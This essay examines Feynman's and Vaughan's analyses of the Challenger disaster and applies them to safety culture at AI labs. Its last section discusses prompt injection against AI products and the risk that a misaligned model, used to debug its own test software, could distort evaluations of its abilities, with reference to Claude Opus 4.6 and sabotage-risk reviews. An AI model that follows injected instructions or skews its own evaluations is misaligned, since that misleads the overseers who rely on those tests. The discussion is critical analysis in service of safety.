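# What the Challenger disaster teaches about safety culture at AI labs: Feynman's appendix and Vaughan's normalization of deviance

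## What did Feynman find wrong with NASA's judgment of risk?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two solid rocket boosters helped lift each shuttle. Each booster was a stack of steel segments packed with fuel, and a pair of rubber rings (O-rings) sealed every joint between segments. On Challenger, a joint low on the right-hand booster leaked. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated for President Reagan, blamed a faulty joint design that was too sensitive to cold, among other things. According to its chapter *The Cause of the Accident*, the air at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the coldest point of the joint was near 28°F. The joint opens slightly as the booster comes up to pressure, which takes about six-tenths of a second,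 and the ring has to spring out to fill the gap, but rubber that cold springs back too slowly. Hot gas escaped, the leak grew into a flame that reached the main fuel tank, and aerodynamic forces tore the shuttle apart.

Richard Feynman, a Nobel laureate in physics from Caltech, sat on the commission and wrote up some of his findings separately in Appendix F of its report. In this appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he asked how NASA, the US space agency, had come to think the shuttle so safe, and whether the habits that led the agency to accept the seals also affected the engines and the computers. Writers on AI safety now draw on the appendix and on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

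### Nine years of damaged seals

The joint had shown problems as early as 1977, when Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, filled a motor case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would close the joint more tightly, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches. According to the commission's chapter *An Accident Rooted in History*, Thiokol did not think the opening would cause serious problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, thought it would. He called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and drafted a memo in January 1978 that warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The commission found no reply to it.

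After the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a ring 0.28 inches thick. The design allowed for no burning. Nobody raised the damage at the top level of the next Flight Readiness Review, the series of formal meetings at which NASA and its contractors certified a shuttle as fit to fly. In December 1982 Marshall conceded Ray's point that the second ring might no longer seal once the motor passed 40% of its operating pressure, so the joint had no reliable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol continued to treat the second ring as a working backup in all but the worst cases.

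The damage became common from 1984, partly because of a safety check. Technicians tested the seals by pumping air between the two rings. Over time they raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, because the putty that shielded the rings from heat could hide a leak at low pressure. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and hot gas ran through them at ignition. As the test pressure rose, the share of flights with damaged or overheated rings in the nozzle joints went from 12% to 56% to 88%. Both organisations knew of this side effect and accepted it.

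They also needed a figure for how much burning was too much. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away would still seal. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint burned 0.171 inches deep and never sealed. The second ring also burned, but it held. Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each of the next six flights. When Challenger launched, the tracking system mistakenly listed the problem as closed.

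Data from earlier flights also showed the effect of cold. The rings in the joints between segments had heat damage on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above, and on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below. The commission found that nobody had made this comparison before the accident. Thiokol's engineers did argue against launching in the cold the night before the launch, but managers overruled them.

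### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman began with a disagreement about how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers estimated roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's management estimated 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

For an outside check, Feynman turned to Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, whose job included deciding whether the shuttle should carry explosives so that controllers could destroy it if it fell towards a city. Feynman (1987) recalled in a lecture at Caltech that senior NASA officials had told Ullian the shuttle was too safe to need them. Ullian had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman generously left out the early flights of new designs and thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature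 rocket. With special care over parts and inspection, a rate a little better than 1 in 100 might be possible, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

NASA's officials replied that Ullian's rockets were uncrewed, and that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the chance *was* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be. The officials added that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgment rather than numerical probabilities. Feynman replied that, if so, it was odd that the engineers' judgment and the managers' differed by a factor of a thousand.

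The origin of the low figure supports Feynman. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a paper by Jones from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes three risk studies that NASA needed because a shuttle was going to carry a space probe with plutonium aboard. The first found that solid boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that these figures had no quantitative basis and put the rate at around 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and put the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000. The managers had set aside the data they already had, so better data might not have corrected their estimate.

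Feynman found a similar split over the shuttle's main engines. At a meeting at Marshall, he asked three engineers and a manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. He recalled in the lecture that the engineers all wrote something close to 1 in 200, though the appendix gives 1 in 300 for Marshall's engineers. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said that success was 100% certain, and then, as the engineers stared at him, put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000.

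The split between engineers and managers was less clear than this account suggests, though. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the engine manufacturer, estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000, while an independent consultant estimated it at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Assuming one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds, equivalent to 500 missions for a single engine, he put the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting faults that engineers knew about and had not fixed.

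### What a run of successes proves

Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle program, and the previous 24 had all returned safely. Feynman thought this record had harmed NASA's judgment of risk. He saw a "gradually decreasing strictness" in the Flight Readiness Reviews, where a risk became acceptable because a shuttle had already flown with it without disaster. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first pull of the trigger is little comfort for the next.

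A simple calculation, which is not Feynman's own, shows how little the 24 safe flights could prove. It assumes that every flight carried the same independent risk. If the engineers were right that the risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99^24, or about 79%. If the managers were right that it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was 99.98%. Both groups should therefore have expected the record they saw, and it gave almost no reason to prefer one figure to the other. At a risk of about 12% per flight, 24 straight successes would happen only 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the record ruled out only risks worse than about one in eight.

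NASA's later estimate came close to that limit. After three decades of flights, its analysts put the true risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger, collectSPACE reported. At those rates, the chance of 24 safe flights was about 7%, and even the engineers of 1986 had underestimated the risk by a factor of ten. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a NASA analysis of the same history, found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its causes. It fell in steps, mostly after the accidents had exposed those causes.

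The shuttle program ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The second loss was Columbia, whose heat shield failed on re-entry. If the estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

But Feynman thought NASA could learn the risk without waiting for a crash. If failure is as rare as 1 in 100,000, flights should go by without incident, but if it is much more common, there will be near misses, such as the flights that came back with burned rings. NASA could learn far more about the danger from those flights than from the number of safe landings, provided that someone read the burns as warnings.

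### A safety factor of three

NASA took earlier ring damage as evidence of a safety margin. In the reviews for Challenger, officials noted that on a flight a year earlier, the burn had reached only a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, technicians had to cut a full radius deep before a ring failed. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman thought this got the term backwards. An engineer who designs a bridge to hold three times its expected load is leaving room for unknown loads and flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor even if it is still standing, because the design has failed under a load it should have carried without damage. The O-rings were not designed to burn, so any burning meant that engineers did not understand what was happening in the joint. Without that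 understanding, they could not rule out that the next burn would be three times deeper.

Feynman also criticized how much people trusted NASA and Thiokol's mathematical model of the O-ring erosion, though he had no great objection to making such a model. The model assumed that a jet of hot gas struck the ring and calculated the heat at the point of impact, which he accepted as reasonable physics. To calculate how much rubber that heat would erode, the modellers used a formula based on data from a similar material, in which erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat. They chose 0.58 because it gave the closest fit, but some data points were still twice as high as the fitted curve and others half as high, so erosion twice as deep as predicted was quite possible from the formula's error alone. The strength of the jet also depended on holes in the putty, which nobody could predict, and a ring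 could leak without burning through.

The ring that burned in April 1985 supports his criticism, because it eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained to the commission that the maximum applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one never had. That was true, but it meant the model was useless for the failure that mattered most, a ring that did not seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the one for the joints between segments was suspect too.

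### The turbine blades

Feynman examined the main engines to see whether the seals were an isolated problem in an otherwise sound programme. There he could trace how a single rule changed. The rule resembled the one the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify aircraft engines, which requires two sample engines to run without failure for twice the running time being approved. The FAA counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure.

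NASA first shifted the rule from whole engines to components, because it replaced parts so often that no engine stayed the same for long. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of the high-pressure fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The new rule let blades run for up to 1,375 seconds. The reply to any objection that this removed the factor of two was that one turbine had run 3,800 seconds without a crack, so a limit of 1,375 was more conservative than half that time, 1,900 seconds.

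Feynman found every step of the reply wrong. The crack-free turbine was a single lucky sample, and two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The factor of two was indeed gone. The 1,375 seconds was only the time when inspectors found a crack. Their previous inspection, at 1,100 seconds, had found none, so the crack could have formed at any point in between, and later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds.

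Finally, NASA replaced the FAA's definition of "failure" with one that counted only a blade that had broken right through. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He granted that the reasoning behind the change might be correct. Cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights, and three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades without losing a blade. A new blade design also seemed to have stopped the cracking. But he objected that each time the hardware missed the standard, NASA found a plausible reason to change it.

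### The group that kept its standards

Feynman did not find the same decline in standards in the shuttle's flight software, which had more than 250,000 lines of code. Programmers checked each new line, then each module, then the whole system. A separate group with what he called an "adversary attitude" then tested the finished program as if they were a customer who had just received it. NASA treated any error found at this stage as serious and studied how it had arisen. This had happened only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests because so many flights had gone well. Feynman urged NASA to refuse, since even a small change in one part of a program can cause errors in another.

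This is the most useful comparison in the appendix because the programmers worked for the same agency and towards the same launch dates as the people responsible for the seals, so pressure on the agency as a whole cannot explain the difference between them. Testers from outside the development team may explain much of it, but the programmers could also crash a program in a simulator as often as they liked. NASA had designed the engines as a whole instead of testing each component first, so looking for a fault could mean destroying an entire engine. The software group's good habits also didn't extend to the rest of NASA. Some temperature sensors that supplied data to the computers kept failing, and NASA was still using them 18 months later, when two failed at the same time and it had to call off a launch.

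Feynman put the real chance of losing a shuttle at about one in a hundred. He thought that engineers could not meet the original, cautious criteria fast enough for the launch schedule, so people altered the criteria, subtly and with apparently logical arguments, to keep flights on time. Managers claimed the chance of losing a shuttle was a thousand times lower. Feynman left open whether they said this to reassure the government and protect their funding, or sincerely believed it, in which case they and their engineers were barely communicating. In a lecture the following year, he combined the two explanations, suggesting that NASA had exaggerated to Congress how cheaply and how often the shuttle would fly, and that its leaders then preferred not to hear from engineers who knew better. He added that many people had told him he was wrong.

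Feynman ended the appendix by saying what NASA owed the public. He asked it to propose only schedules it could meet, to be realistic about costs and about other ways of reaching space, and to tell citizens frankly what the risks were, even if the government then declined to pay. For a technology to succeed, he wrote, "reality must take precedence over public relations, for nature cannot be fooled." He thought NASA had encouraged ordinary people, such as Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher who died on Challenger, to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner.

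## What did Vaughan mean by the normalization of deviance, and was schedule pressure to blame?

Feynman left open whether NASA's managers believed their own figures. When Vaughan began studying the accident in 1986, she assumed they did not. She recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she was looking for a case of an organisation breaking rules, and NASA seemed typical. She expected to find amoral calculation, meaning that managers knew the danger, weighed it against the consequences of delay and went ahead. The official investigation appeared to support this, especially its account of a telephone conference the night before the launch.

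### The teleconference of January 27

NASA called off a launch on January 27 because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning. That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature would fall far below freezing overnight. Most of the main participants in what followed later testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, asked the company to involve Robert Lund, its vice president for engineering, because he wanted engineers, not programme managers, to make the decision.

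At 8:45 that evening, 34 people in Utah, at Marshall in Alabama and at Kennedy joined a call. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold would make the rings slow to seal. He compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His main evidence was a launch in January 1985, when the seals were at 53°F, the coldest yet. Afterwards he had found jet-black grease between the two rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight looked much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. Lund then said that Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F.

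George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled", though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy, the booster manager, objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. With a limit of 53°F, he said, NASA might have to wait until April. (He thought only the people beside him at Kennedy heard that remark.)

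Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case again, with Thompson sketching the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not. When the call resumed, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

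Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always needed to convince Marshall that its motors were ready to fly. That night, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he didn't notice the change until days later. The burden of proof had moved to the people who wanted to wait, and they could not have met it. As Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearing, five of the joints on Challenger did not fail, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

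At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and warned him that heavy seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that issue resolved at his own level. Neither Aldrich, nor his superior at headquarters, nor the launch director knew that Thiokol had objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

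Nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the call either. The commission's chapter *The Silent Safety Program* describes how weak NASA's safety staff had become. The chief engineer, responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall and Kennedy, safety offices reported to the managers whose work they checked, and Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the number of flights grew.

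The commission devoted another chapter to schedule pressure. According to Vaughan's summary in *System Effects*, it found that NASA had sped up the launch schedule without the resources to meet it, and had declared the shuttle "operational" after only four test flights. A House committee that investigated separately also criticised the competitive and budgetary pressure on the agency.

### The rules that nobody broke

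Vaughan had planned to compare NASA with cases of corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains why that plan failed. Her definition of misconduct required broken rules, so she checked the three most controversial violations that the commission had identified against NASA's procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, she found that the managers had followed the rules.

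Commission members were angry that Mulloy had repeatedly waived a formal constraint on launching, and they took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review. Feynman had been astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters. Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too, and later found the 1981 document that explained them. Since nobody could remove every risk from an experimental vehicle, engineers had to decide before each launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable. Even Boisjoly's written warning of a "catastrophe" in 1985 used an official category, which NASA applied to more than 700 shuttle parts. Vaughan argues that Boisjoly's colleagues therefore did not read it as the alarm that outsiders later saw.

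Vaughan reconstructed nine years of decisions from an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, some 9,000 pages of government interviews and many interviews of her own. She concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake, not misconduct.

Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules is probably too strong. The commission cited a written requirement that project offices tell the next level of management about launch constraints, and Marshall had not done so. But the commission also found that NASA's reporting rules were scattered across many documents, with little agreement on which applied, and that a 1983 revision had removed most of what Marshall had to report. The lapse could as easily have come from confusion as from concealment. It also doesn't undermine her main finding that NASA accepted the O-ring risk openly and through its normal procedures.

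### One round of O-ring damage

The normalization of deviance is Vaughan's term for how an organisation comes to treat a departure from its own safety standard as normal because earlier departures did no visible harm. At NASA it happened through a five-step cycle: a sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. A safe return then became part of the evidence for the next review.

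The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the second shuttle accident, discusses the cold launch of January 1985, which started one such round. The sign of danger was blackened material between the rings, which indicated that the joint had nearly failed. NASA acknowledged the damage in the readiness review for the next mission. Engineers studied it and concluded that the erosion of the first ring was within past experience, that the second ring was undamaged, and that such cold was unlikely to return to Florida, so NASA accepted the risk and kept flying.

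The engineers realised in 1985 that they needed data on how cold affected the seals. But they had just classed the problem as acceptable, so collecting the data was not urgent. When Marshall asked Boisjoly for numbers a year later, he had none. By accepting the risk, NASA had made it less likely that anyone would gather the evidence to overturn that decision.

After the first damage, engineers stopped judging the rings against the original design, which allowed no erosion, and used their own limit for how much a ring could survive. They took damage within that limit as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted, and if worse damage did no harm, they could use a new analysis to raise the limit. The Columbia board compared this growing body of experience to an "elastic waistband". Aldrich's testimony about the paperwork fits that description. The review after the cold launch cited a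 1984 review for its only technical data, and later reviews recorded little more than that erosion had happened again and was not a concern.

Even the engineers who tried to stop Challenger's launch argued from past flights. They proposed a minimum launch temperature of 53°F because it was the coldest at which NASA had flown, although the flight at that temperature had alarmed them. McDonald understood that the motor was supposed to be qualified only down to 40°F. He could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F.

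### Why it went on for nine years

Vaughan gives three reasons why the cycle continued. The first, which she calls the "production of culture", is that the people working on the boosters built up a shared belief that the joint was safe. The signs they saw were easy to misread. After a flight with damage, they would make a fix, and several flights would then return without damage, so the fix seemed to have worked. Some damage seemed to come from a freak event, like the cold of January 1985, and once damage became frequent, it looked routine.

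The "culture of production" refers to pressures from outside the group. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle programme, and the agency promised frequent flights to secure its funding. Engineers' training and earlier workplaces had also taught them to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on seals. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings".

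Vaughan blames schedule pressure, but she thinks it influenced which problems seemed serious enough to stop for, rather than driving managers to launch despite a danger they recognised. As evidence, she points out how often NASA delayed launches. It postponed Challenger's last launch three times and the launch of the mission before it seven times. The booster engineers who opposed launching Challenger had once caused a two-month delay. NASA also stopped flights to repair faults it considered dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. These delays are good evidence against simple recklessness, though each one also put more pressure on the flights that followed. One booster manager remembered the system as "about to come down under its own weight" as launches became more frequent.

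Her third reason is structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and the hierarchy keep people who could intervene from learning how serious a problem is, without anyone meaning to hide it. Many people at NASA knew that O-rings eroded, but senior officials heard about it as something the experts had already dealt with. In the Flight Readiness Reviews, thick packets of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top. NASA's outside safety panel inspected only occasionally and relied on the agency's engineers to tell it what was serious. Mulloy's call to Aldrich about the parachutes fits this pattern, since Mulloy said he was following the usual division of responsibilities.

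### Engineers, managers and power

Feynman blamed management for exaggerating the shuttle's reliability. Vaughan found that engineers as well as managers had accepted the O-ring risk, and that the engineers who opposed launching Challenger had prepared the analyses that justified earlier flights. Boisjoly, one of those engineers, told the commission that one of his charts from the night before the launch set out "the rationale for why we were continuing to fly".

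Vaughan also thought the commission had heard a one-sided sample of witnesses. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference, it called the seven who opposed the launch and none of those who supported it. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room in Utah had spoken in favour of launching. Both accounts may be true, because supporters could have kept quiet or been on the line from Marshall.

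The Columbia board's report also rejects Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. A player knows the gun may go off, whereas NASA's staff believed their analysis had shown the flights to be safe. This is a fair point about what they believed, but Feynman's criticism of their reasoning holds even if they were sincere.

Before publishing her book, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the people she had interviewed at NASA and Thiokol. Most of them corrected minor facts. Only Boisjoly objected to the argument. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had fought the launch harder than anyone, and he felt her explanation left him no capacity to act.

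In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, another sociologist, Charles Perrow, objected that Vaughan had used culture to explain what should have been explained by power. The teleconference partly supports this objection. Thiokol's managers and engineers were looking at the same data, but only the managers had a vote, and Lund changed his position after NASA, Thiokol's customer, had rejected it. Mason, however, said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his own thinking.

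Vaughan's theory does include power. She traces engineers' outlook to the companies and governments that train and employ them, and NASA's tight budgets to the White House and Congress. But in her account power acts mostly in advance, by shaping what people take for granted. That explains nine years of accepted erosion well, though it is less convincing for the half hour in which Thiokol's managers overruled engineers who were arguing against the launch.

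### Columbia

Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, after a large piece of insulating foam struck its left wing during launch. The board found that NASA had treated foam much as it had treated the O-rings. The shuttle was not designed to be hit by foam, but foam may have come loose on every mission, and NASA came to see the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers classified this event as less serious than earlier ones like it, and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight.

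While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for military images of the wing. Managers cancelled the initial request and told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the images. Once again, engineers had to prove that a flight was unsafe. Safety staff attended the meetings this time, but according to the board they "simply listened and concurred".

The board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan joined the board's staff and wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006), so the board's conclusion does not independently confirm her theory.

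Vaughan had predicted another disaster in her 1996 book, but that is also weak evidence for her explanation. Anyone who accepted Feynman's estimate of 1 in 100 would have put the chance of at least one more loss at 59% over the 88 flights after Challenger, up to and including Columbia's last. The similarities in how NASA handled the damage before the two accidents are better evidence. O-ring engineers had written a series of worried memos before Challenger, but the board found no such series about the foam. This difference also fits her account, because if managers had been taking chances with a danger they understood, one would expect someone to have been warning about it.

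### Replacing managers or changing the structure

If the managers of 1986 knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, NASA needed to replace them or limit their power. But if they honestly misjudged the risk because of how NASA worked, new managers in the same jobs would probably repeat the mistake. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the launch decision soon moved to other posts or retired early, and 17 years later different managers made a similar mistake.

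That is a good reason to doubt that replacing managers is enough, but it doesn't show that changing the structure would work. NASA only partly carried out the structural changes the commission asked for. It set up a new safety office at headquarters but did not give it direct authority over safety staff elsewhere, and safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the activities they were checking. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff again.

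The Columbia board recommended an independent authority over technical requirements, with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority could stop both reckless managers and honest ones who had misjudged the risk, so NASA could create it without first settling the argument about motives. The board also said that individuals were still accountable for their actions, and it asked the White House and Congress to take responsibility for the strain their decisions had put on NASA.

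NASA's leaders found the idea of changing their culture harder to grasp. Before each accident, an engineer had tried to prevent it but backed down when managers opposed him. After Vaughan gave a presentation at headquarters, two administrators asked her why replacing those engineers wasn't the solution. In December 2003 NASA invited companies to bid for a contract to fix its culture. It gave them three weeks to apply, later extended by ten days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months, in time for the scheduled review of whether the shuttle could fly again.

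## How do commentators apply these lessons to AI labs, and where does the comparison fail?

Writers on AI safety often cite Challenger, but they disagree about what it shows. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside used it in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) to argue that skilled people with good intentions can cause a catastrophe even without competitive pressure. Several later writers use it to argue that competition weakens safety standards. The official investigations fit the later argument better, since both the commission and the House committee criticised the pressure on NASA. But Vaughan's account is also consistent with the earlier argument, because by 1985 people at NASA routinely accepted O-ring damage, whether or not they were under immediate pressure.

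### Should safety be a separate team?

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, a team it had formed ten months earlier to study how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned and said publicly that he had disagreed with senior management about how to build such systems safely. In *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, Dean Ball (2024) thought the breakup was probably healthy. He argued that a separate safety team acts as an internal watchdog, and the engineers and managers it watches may learn to discount its warnings. For example, he wrote, safety teams raised concerns before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents about the problem that later proved fatal, and NASA ignored them, partly because it treated safety as a formality.

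The investigations found that the engineers who worked on the O-rings were the ones who warned about them, while safety staff were absent from the call before Challenger's launch and went along with the managers during Columbia's flight. The safety staff depended on the people they checked, so too much separation was hardly the problem. The software testers Feynman praised were also a separate team.

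Ball's argument is stronger if it is about who knows most. Boisjoly understood the danger because he had examined the blackened grease, and a safety officer in another building might have missed it. Ball also wants to keep some central oversight. But Thiokol's engineers had the knowledge and still lost the argument, because only the managers had a vote. Moving safety researchers into product teams may bring them closer to the problems without giving them any more power to stop a release.

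OpenAI has since gone further in this direction, according to Miao Zheng's *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a former head of alignment who became vice president for research and safety. Chen said this would bring safety into decisions about models and releases earlier and more directly. He also wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. Safety staff who join early can change a design while that is still easy, but they can stop a launch only if the people who want to release quickly cannot overrule them.

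### Products that have worked so far

Simon Willison's blog post *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) discusses an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's term to companies that build products on language models. These models do not follow instructions reliably, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, which is called prompt injection. Companies still let model output trigger actions with real consequences, and when nothing goes wrong for a while, they drop the human checks. Rehberger argues that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

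Feynman objected to treating past successful flights as evidence of safety, and the same reasoning fails for AI models because a run of successes can occur even when each trial carries a real risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a review of a model Anthropic released that February, reports that in one set of tests the model withstood attacks in about 98% of the browsing sessions in which it was attacked. If each session carried the same independent risk, the model would withstand the attacks in 20 such sessions in a row about two times in three. A company could easily see that record and conclude that the problem was over. An attacker can also wait until the model has access to something worth stealing, so a clean record is even less reassuring than it was for the shuttle.

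Willison explains "deviance" as ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing standards. Only the relaxing of standards matches Vaughan, who found that NASA's managers largely followed their protocols while the standard for acceptable damage loosened. The difference matters because a company can enforce checks that staff are skipping, but enforcement will not help if everyone completes the checks and they no longer catch anything.

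### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay from spring 2026, draws more fully on both Feynman and Vaughan and contrasts Challenger with the Moon landings. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, NASA stopped crewed flights for about twenty months and redesigned the spacecraft, although it was racing the Soviet Union. According to the essay, NASA also tested each stage before moving to the next and never let a contractor be the only judge of its own work. The essay argues that AI labs could do the same, but that Anthropic is following the path that led to Challenger.

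NASA did reorder Apollo's steps under schedule pressure, although the essay states that it skipped no step and redefined no milestone to suit the schedule. The essay's own list has Apollo 8 orbiting the Moon before Apollo 9 tested the lunar module near Earth. NASA had planned to test the module first, but in August 1968 the module was running late and there were fears that the Soviet Union would send people around the Moon before the Americans did, so NASA sent Apollo 8 there without it. NASA later dropped a planned test of the lunar module and the main spacecraft in high Earth orbit. Apollo 8 succeeded, but that does not prove that the risk was small. The essay comes close to the inference Feynman criticised when it takes the Moon landings as proof that Apollo's methods were sound. The long stop after the fire is better evidence, because NASA accepted the delay while it was still competing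 with the Soviet Union.

The main evidence against Anthropic comes from its own system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and the company's tests of it. Anthropic disclosed in the card that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, to analyse results and to fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could use such work to distort measurements of its abilities.

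The essay quotes this passage accurately but leaves out some of its context. Anthropic said the risk was not significant this time because its usual training was unlikely to give the model dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals. It also said it was developing mitigations, but the essay quotes only the promise to monitor the risk. The essay also asserts that nobody independently checked the affected software. Anthropic's passage mentions no such check, which is a fair reason for worry, but it does not say there was none.

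A separate critique, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* (2026), calls Anthropic's reasoning circular, because the tool used to look for the problem might have been its cause. This is a serious objection to the second reason, but a weaker one to the first, which is about training methods and does not depend on tests that Opus 4.6 had touched. Anthropic also let outsiders examine its reasoning the month after the release. *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. The review drew partly on METR's own measurements, so not all of the evidence came from Anthropic.

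Another part of the card looks more like NASA. Anthropic's safety framework calls for an extra safeguard once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic had set benchmark thresholds in advance, below which it could easily rule this out, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. On one task, the model sped up a piece of code 427-fold with an experimental set-up. The threshold was a 300-fold speed-up, which represented about 40 hours of expert work.

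With the benchmarks no longer informative, Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought the model unlikely to replace such a researcher even after three months of work on its tools, three thought it likely, and two thought it could do so already. Anthropic went back to those last five and found that they had been judging an easier or different threshold or had changed their minds on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model had reached the threshold. In the second part of his review, Mowshowitz wondered whether the follow-up had in effect reminded the five how much depended on their not saying yes. They may have had good reasons for revising their answers, but if nobody questioned the other eleven as closely, the follow-up could only reduce the number of yes answers.

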